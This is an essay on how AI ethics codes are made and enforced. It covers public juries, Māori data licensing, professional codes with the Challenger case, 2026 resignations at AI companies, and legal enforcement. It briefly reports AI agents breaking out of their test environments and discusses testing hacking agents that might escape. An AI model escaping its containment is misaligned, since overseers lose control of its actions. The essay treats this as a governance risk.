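In the two medical settings, jurors cared mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order the balls came up in. In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy, because a job may have several suitable candidates, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. They argued most passionately about criminal justice. Many wanted offenders to get reasons they could respond to, and some doubted that software could judge a person's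 potential to reoffend.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation in all circumstances might go against what people want. Their conclusion is useful to anyone drafting an AI code, because many codes call for explanations in general terms. The researchers contrast their result with a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI. But the doctors did not have to choose between explanations and accuracy, so the survey does not show that doctors and the public disagree.

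The juries also disagreed, even though both had heard the same evidence. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. A company that held only one jury could have got a clear answer or no answer, depending on the city.

The choice of witnesses may have influenced the difference between settings. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to the patients' side, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the recruitment scenario, they heard from agency staff, who use such systems, but not from job applicants. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, although in practice a simple system that people can understand is sometimes just as accurate as a more complex one.

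The survey *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives some support to the medical results. Participants used a slider to trade accuracy against explanation in five uses of AI, and they tended to put accuracy first. They had read short definitions instead of spending a week hearing witnesses as the jurors did, so the jurors' preference for accuracy in medicine is unlikely to come only from how the organisers ran the juries.

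Britain's data protection regulator consulted the jurors but was not bound by their votes. It helped pay for the juries and drew on the results for guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance asks organisations to consider the context in which they use AI, which fits the jurors' votes.

### Conditional judgments in place of codes

Geoff Mulgan, then head of the British innovation foundation Nesta, suggested a format that groups like these could use to record their conclusions. In *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)*, he argues that people seldom deduce what to do from principles. Nesta had found that members of the public reason subtly about real dilemmas, such as those involving health data. He writes that they produce "ethical strings", in which they accept a use under certain constraints and with certain oversight, and name a trigger that would make everyone reconsider.

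The jurors' comments on kidneys could become a string of this kind. A hospital may match kidneys to patients with a system that gives no reasons if the system is more accurate than specialists and a doctor tells patients the result and answers their questions. An independent body checks how the system treats very ill patients, since some jurors worried that past data would include few of them. If very ill patients have worse results than other patients, the hospital must reconsider using the system.

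This is much easier to apply than the word "transparency". But a string is also a conditional rule, and a hospital that collected fifty would have a code. Somebody has to watch for the trigger. Mulgan gives no evidence beyond Nesta's own experience that groups write good strings or that organisations follow them.

Mulgan didn't expect good reasoning to be enough. He thought journalists, activists, officials and academics who documented abuses had changed AI far more than professional ethicists had. One of his examples resembles the Axon resignations. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian stopped advising Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that was planning a district in Toronto, because she thought she would have more influence from outside.

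### A licence for Māori language data

Some communities have gone beyond giving advice and written the rules themselves. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, began as a radio station in 1990 and built up thousands of hours of recordings, many of elders speaking local forms of Māori. In May 2013 it met with elders and other native speakers, who confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the language and adopted two resolutions that directed it toward digital work. From 2018 it used its data to develop speech recognition and the first synthetic Māori voice.

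Such recordings are valuable to AI companies, and people who upload them to a large platform may give the platform rights over them. Te Hiku built its own site and wrote a Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku's own account, describes the organisation as the guardian of the data, not its owner. Te Hiku believes any benefit should go back to the people the data came from. It does not release the data openly, because it thinks richer outsiders would profit from it first. It judges requests for access by tikanga, or Māori custom.

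This licence is a legal document rather than a code of ethics in the usual sense, but it also sets out how people ought to behave. It has more force than most codes. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes how developers who want to connect their software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a binding agreement. They may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collections of Māori text and speech.

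The licence forbids surveillance outright, but a request that the text doesn't mention goes to people who weigh it according to custom. Te Hiku calls it a "living" licence and expects to revise it.

It binds only those who sign it. OpenAI did not have to sign anything to train Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in 2022, on internet audio that included more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights. She thinks Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse.

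Te Hiku acknowledges that a community that withholds data to protect it may also keep it from its own descendants. It put its archive on a site members can reach, partly because about 84 per cent of the five tribes' members live outside the region. Its staff still defend the restrictions. Jones, Mahelona, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Kaitiaki*, argue that the usual case for open data ignores how it can harm Indigenous peoples.

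The dispute has continued. In June 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) described a storage network that a Māori organisation was setting up independently of government sites. In November, the Māori technologist Amber Craig told an Indigenous technology summit that communities lose value when they keep handing data to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

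African researchers have borrowed from the Māori example. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents a licence for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language with about eight million native speakers. Researchers and African companies can use the recordings free of charge. Companies from elsewhere pay a fee, which must go towards collecting more data in the language, and this work provides paid jobs for its speakers. *Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on another South African speech collection, cites the licence as part of a wider shift towards community control.

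The Esethu licence is less clearly a community's own work than Te Hiku's. People from two companies, several research groups and a law firm wrote the paper, while the eight speakers in the first dataset were recruited to read magazine articles aloud. The benefits are also uncertain. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but that depends on revenue growing as they assume. A company in Lagos can also use the recordings without paying, although it may have no closer connection to isiXhosa speakers than a company in London.

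### Participation as decoration

Companies can use participation as they use ethics, to look responsible without changing anything. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing" and distinguishes three forms of participation. In participation as work, people improve AI systems by labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without being paid or even knowing they are doing it. In participation as consultation, a company brings people in for a short project. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

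Consultation easily becomes a performance. Some cities require public workshops before they approve a building, and planners can hold the workshop and then ignore what people say. Sloane and colleagues think AI companies have a further problem because they profit by selling a product in new places at little extra cost. A company may consult people in one city, then sell the system in a hundred others where nobody has been asked. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can achieve participation as justice under those conditions. Te Hiku avoids much of this difficulty because it works for a particular community and doesn't need to spread its tools everywhere.

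Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, paying people for their contributions, designing each consultation for its setting, and creating a public database of cases in which participation failed. As a simple safeguard, a company could also publish what participants asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. Outsiders can read the materials and reports of the British juries, but they can't check the Dumfries House Principles in this way because the participants drafted them in confidence.

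### Unrepresentative groups and mistaken majorities

The people who take part may not resemble those they are supposed to speak for. The British organisers took more care than most, but they recruited 32 of their 36 jurors through a job website, and people who rarely go online had little chance of applying. Members of a community also disagree with each other. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data, has proposed five more licences based on Te Hiku's, arguing that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have often relied on European views of Māori society and neglected traditional models of ownership.

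An expert committee is usually even less representative, so this is a reason to choose participants better rather than leave them out. Even a group of 36 that perfectly matched the British population would probably include nobody waiting for a kidney. If a system mainly affects a minority, members of that minority need reserved seats, or at least a place among the witnesses.

A representative majority can still be wrong. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections. Women had no vote on the question, so the example shows the danger of excluding the people most affected as much as the danger of majority rule. But majorities also mistreat minorities who can vote, and a community could approve a policing system that most residents like because it watches other people. Basic rights should therefore limit what any community can decide, as they limit parliaments.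 Experts need limits too, since doctors ran the Tuskegee study.

### Dangers that cross borders

Community-based ethics works best when the people who decide also bear the consequences. This condition holds for a licence for Māori recordings, but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because an outbreak could reach people who never had a say. Mulgan mostly set such dangers aside and considered worries about the "singularity", or runaway machine intelligence, interesting but irrelevant. That position has become harder to maintain since AI agents began breaking out of their test environments.

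Ordinary people can judge technical dangers if they have time and help. In 1976, a year after the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where the public had no say, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. None of the members worked in the field. After months of hearing scientists on both sides, they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra precautions. The residents neither panicked nor simply deferred to the universities, and the council made their recommendation law in 1977.

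However, Cambridge could regulate only the laboratories within its borders. Biologists could have moved to another city if it had banned the research, and a dangerous organism could have spread beyond the city if its rules had been too lenient. A town that refused to host the training of a powerful AI model would have the same problem.

For dangers of this kind, experts have to estimate how likely a disaster is and which precautions would work. But they have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept, or for whose benefit, and the companies' own experts have a stake in that decision. A wider public could set that limit on risk without seeing the secret details of the safeguards, and independent specialists with access to those details could check whether a company stays within it.

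Nobody has yet given a worldwide public that power. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery for a Global Assembly on climate change, which presented a declaration at that year's United Nations climate conference. The assembly showed that people from very different countries can deliberate together, with interpreters and pay for their time. But no government had to follow the declaration, so the members were consulted at most.

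## Whether a code can do more than list rules

Whether experts or communities write a code, other people have to apply it. The philosopher John Ladd, whom Lichtenberg was answering, thought this made the whole enterprise a mistake. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), which he subtitled "An Intellectual and Moral Confusion", he allowed that a professional society could write useful regulations, but denied that these could be ethics. His main argument has three premises:

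1. Ethics is open-ended reasoning, in which people examine their principles, criticise them and sometimes change their minds.
2. Nobody can settle questions of this kind by vote, agreement or decree.
3. A society that adopts a code of ethics is trying to settle them in just that way.

Ladd concluded that a code of ethics is a contradiction, and that a professional society that adds penalties to its code has written something closer to law. He also denied that professionals have an ethics of their own, since an engineer must be honest and avoid harming people for the same reasons as anyone else. He feared that codes do damage, because members who comply may grow complacent, and rules about gifts or credit for work may distract them from their profession's overall effect on society.

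Lichtenberg replied that a code creates only a presumption, which leaves professionals free to think. The third premise is also doubtful. A group can agree on what its members will do without claiming to have settled what is right. For example, drivers who agree to keep left each gain a moral reason to do so, even though they haven't shown that the left is morally better than the right.

### Davis and the Challenger launch

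In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis defended codes of ethics as agreements among members of a profession. In his view, a profession is a group of people who serve the same ideal and can serve it better by cooperating. A code lets each member know what to expect of the others.

Suppose engineers had no shared agreement to put public safety first. Their work would usually be the same, but sometimes an employer would ask for something profitable that put other people at risk. An engineer could refuse only on personal grounds, and the employer could find someone else. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) add in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that the employer might treat her qualms as a disability, much like a tendency to make errors. If engineers generally put public safety first, her replacement would refuse too, so the employer would gain little by replacing her.

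Davis applied this to the space shuttle Challenger. Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. On the night of 27 January 1986, he had a unanimous recommendation from his engineers not to launch the next morning. The O-rings that sealed the joints between the rockets' segments had eroded on earlier flights, most of all on the coldest one, and the company had done almost no tests below 40°F (4°C). The temperature at lift-off would be close to freezing. Officials at the Space Center were "appalled" by the evidence behind the recommendation, but would not launch without Thiokol's approval. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, the shuttle launched, and all seven astronauts died.

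According to Davis, Lund could not justify making an exception of himself. His reasons were his company's interests and his own, and every engineer under pressure has reasons like those. If they excused Lund, they would excuse everybody, and the agreement would protect no one. His engineers had kept to the agreement that day and were entitled to his support.

The codes of the time required engineers to hold the safety of "the public" paramount, but it was unclear whether that included astronauts working for the customer. Davis answered by asking why engineers would want such a rule. He took "the public" to mean people who lack the information, training or time to protect themselves against an engineer's work. The crew counted as part of the public because nobody had told them about the danger from the O-rings. Ladd valued this kind of reasoning, and Davis was able to do it starting from a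 code.

The case is better evidence of what Lund owed his colleagues than of what codes achieve, because the engineers had codes and the shuttle still launched. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the failure back several years. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk, largely by following their own procedures. By the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers were arguing against a standard they had helped to set.

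### Whether AI developers have such an agreement

Davis's argument depends on engineers generally acting as the code requires. If they do not, the code is a "dead letter", and Lund would have had only his private judgment to go on.

Many AI developers share a concern that could be the basis for an agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. But an employee can sign such a letter without telling colleagues which of their employer's requests they would refuse.

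Marks also gave fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building. A developer who accepts this reasoning continues work she thinks is dangerous because she expects someone worse to do it if she stops. Davis's agreement is meant to make that expectation false, but in AI it may be true. Joe Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If he is right, Davis's condition is not met, and developers have no professional duty to keep an agreement that nobody else is keeping. They would still have the ordinary duty not to endanger people.

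AI staff have the bargaining power to make an agreement work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They used their power to reinstate him, not to stop a dangerous project, but the episode showed that AI staff can act together and that a company can't easily replace them all.

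### Giving reasons and teaching judgement

ACM says its code of ethics is meant to inspire and guide professionals and to serve as a basis for action when someone breaks it. The code explains each principle and recommends open discussion of ethical questions. A reader who knows the reason for a rule can often tell whether it applies to a case the drafters did not foresee.

Davis later helped to draft the ACM/IEEE-CS *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (1999), which consists of eight principles and 80 clauses that give more detail. According to the preamble, the code combines the two because details without aspirations can become "legalistic and tedious", and aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty".

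Suppose a manager at an AI company has to decide whether to test hacking agents on machines connected to the internet. The first principle requires her to act consistently with the public interest, and she may sincerely think that realistic tests serve it. But one clause lets her approve software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests, so she needs evidence that the agents can't get out. The preamble also suggests questions for cases that no clause settles, such as how a reasonably well-informed public would view the decision and how it would affect the people with the least power.

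A code can lose details when it is revised. In 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers told its members to guard against conditions dangerous to life on any work for which they were responsible. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that this rule would have made Lund's duty clear, but that the society's later code mentioned only the public. They also explain that short codes are popular because people can remember them, and because general wording hides disagreements, which makes the codes easier to approve.

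Professionals need practice in applying a code to learn judgement from it, since reading it once seems to change little. The same engineering society has a board that answers members' ethical questions and publishes its opinions. Four volumes collect about 200 of these opinions, covering cases up to 1975. An engineer can look up how experienced colleagues reasoned about a similar problem. AI developers have some teaching cases, including ACM's fictional ones, and a public database of AI incidents. The database records what went wrong but includes no professional ruling on what the people involved should have done. AI companies decide many such questions internally and could publish their reasoning with the confidential details removed.

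### Supporting staff who object

A code can also make it easier for employees to object. Under the software engineering code, managers should neither ask engineers to breach it nor punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Engineers should support colleagues who try to follow it, and report significant violations to the authorities when raising them with the people involved would be impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. But it is not in itself illegal for a manager to ignore these clauses.

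Several people left the leading AI companies in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 7 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

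Nolan reports that Marks and Evan Hubinger, another senior Anthropic employee, publicly endorsed parts of Coxon's warning while still working there. Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is a good sign that they could say so openly, though junior staff may not feel as safe doing so.

OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers at about the same time. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, quotes the company's explanation that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret, but said it was crucial to know what kind of information was involved. A company needs confidentiality rules to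 protect its models from theft but could also use them to silence a critic, and outsiders cannot tell which happened here.

In an open letter on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, told people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. Similarly, under the software engineering code, engineers should avoid associating with organisations that conflict with the code.

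Bengio grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. Another objection to leaving is that if only the most careful people go, those who remain are less likely to refuse a dangerous order, and the company can replace a few objectors. A large group leaving together would have more effect, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that he says needs people like those he is addressing.

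Resigning in protest is expensive, but easier for people who have already made money from their shares. Some readers quoted by 爱范儿 wanted everyone who resigns for reasons of conscience to disclose their holdings. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

Legal protection has improved since then. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits large developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage serious safety risks as part of their job for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. These companies must also give employees an anonymous way to report internally. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered people who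 report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But an engineer who objects only that a project violates the ACM code may still have no protection.

### Making a promise that others can enforce

A published code lets outsiders see what a company has promised, and in some circumstances they can take legal action if the company breaks those promises. In the United States, a business claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted a binding order. In 2019, after the commission concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

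General statements of ethics are much harder to enforce. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had breached the company's standards of conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that HP had misled them by promoting its ethics code while Hurd was ignoring it. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it regarded the code as aspirational, not as a statement that everyone at HP was complying with it.

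An AI company therefore takes a greater legal risk if it says "an outside laboratory tested this model before release" than if it says "we put safety first". This gives lawyers a reason to make codes vague. Deception law also does little about a sincere promise that the company later withdraws in public, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

California's act goes further by requiring a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company still writes the framework, so it can make weak commitments that are easy to keep.

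The European Union relies on a shared text instead. Independent experts wrote its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies, academics and campaign groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of the most advanced models and includes commitments to assess severe risks, involve independent evaluators and report serious incidents.

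Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, yet the Act covers both. Less careful rivals are therefore less able to undercut careful companies than they would be under an ordinary voluntary code.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also keep considerable discretion because they decide what level of risk to accept, though they must justify it to the regulator.

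Ladd would call all this law, not ethics. He may be right, but people whom a model could harm have little reason to care what it is called. No comparable statute backs the White House accord.

### Helping to form a profession

The political philosopher Rob Reich compares AI with a "late-stage teenager" that has discovered its powers before its sense of responsibility has matured (interview in Stanford HAI, *Rob Reich*, 2022). He contrasts it with biomedical research. After Jennifer Doudna helped invent the gene-editing tool CRISPR, she brought researchers and their societies together to set limits on its use, including a moratorium on editing human embryos, eggs and sperm. When a scientist later used CRISPR on embryos, colleagues shut him out of their meetings, journals would not publish him and the Chinese government imprisoned him. Reich could think of almost no AI scientist who had faced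 similar consequences.

He also points to institutions such as hospital ethics committees, the boards that review research on people, and the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve drug trials. He thinks a company's own code achieves little unless its practices spread through the industry, because otherwise bad practice continues at other companies.

The CRISPR story is less encouraging than Reich makes it sound, because the profession punished the scientist, He Jiankui, effectively but did not prevent what he did. He announced in November 2018 that gene-edited twins had already been born. Several American researchers had known of his plans and did not stop him. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a moratorium on such births, which suggests that the earlier limits had not been fully clear.

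AI researchers have also enforced a norm at least once. Reich's example of work that ought to end a career is a model that predicts criminality from a face. In June 2020, more than 2,000 academics and others signed a letter urging Springer Nature not to publish a paper on such a model, and the publisher said it had rejected the paper. This kind of pressure matters to academics because they need journals, but a company can sell access to its models without publishing in one.

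Reich wants leading scientists to speak out, as Bengio did in his letter. Reich also wants outside auditors and something like review boards for AI, of which Stanford's review of grant applications is a small example. Davis defines a profession by a shared practice of serving an ideal, so AI developers could form one without a licence. Software engineers have had a code since 1999 but showed little interest in licences. The American body that sets engineering exams dropped the one for software in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings.

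### Institutional backing and the guidelines of 1931

The University of Oxford project on AI codes warns that many codes "sound amazing" but have little or no effect. They usually lack the training, reporting channels, protection, sanctions and leadership that make a code work.

David Robinson came to a similar conclusion after writing some of the rules. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, according to 爱范儿. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in October 2026, blaming the company's culture rather than a missing rule. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures",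 and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Aviation also shows how an institution can support honesty. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to discipline them. They can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the violation was unintentional and they report it within ten days. The four commitments in the White House accord include no such channel for AI staff.

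A good code can lose its backing, as happened with Germany's 1931 guidelines on medical experiments, which Nazi doctors ignored. In Lübeck in 1930, a tuberculosis vaccine contaminated with dangerous bacteria killed more than 70 babies. Julius Moses, a doctor and Social Democratic member of parliament, had campaigned for years against experiments on poor hospital patients. On 28 February 1931 the interior ministry issued the guidelines, which covered new treatments as well as experiments.

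Besides obtaining consent, researchers had to test on animals first where possible and keep written records, and they could not exploit a patient's poverty. Children had extra protection. Doctors were to sign a commitment to the guidelines when they took a hospital post. The guidelines were in some respects stricter than the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors and officials.

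The Nazi government removed the backing for these guidelines without having to change their wording. From 1933 it drove Jewish and left-wing doctors out of public posts and took control of the medical associations, the press and parliament. Nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the party. The state then held people in concentration camps, where they had no legal protection, and allowed doctors to experiment on them. A doctor who wanted to object could not safely tell anyone. Moses died in the Theresienstadt ghetto in 1942.

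The guidelines may have prevented some ordinary abuses before 1933, and no AI company resembles a dictatorship. But a company can also weaken the support for a code without changing its text. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team the following May, after the team's two leaders resigned, but kept its Preparedness Framework in place.

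The Nuremberg Code had little effect on American researchers at first, since many thought it was meant for Nazis. The Tuskegee study continued until a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Two years later Congress required institutions seeking federal money for research on people to have review boards. By then the principle of consent was more than 40 years old, but researchers now had to satisfy a board before they could begin.
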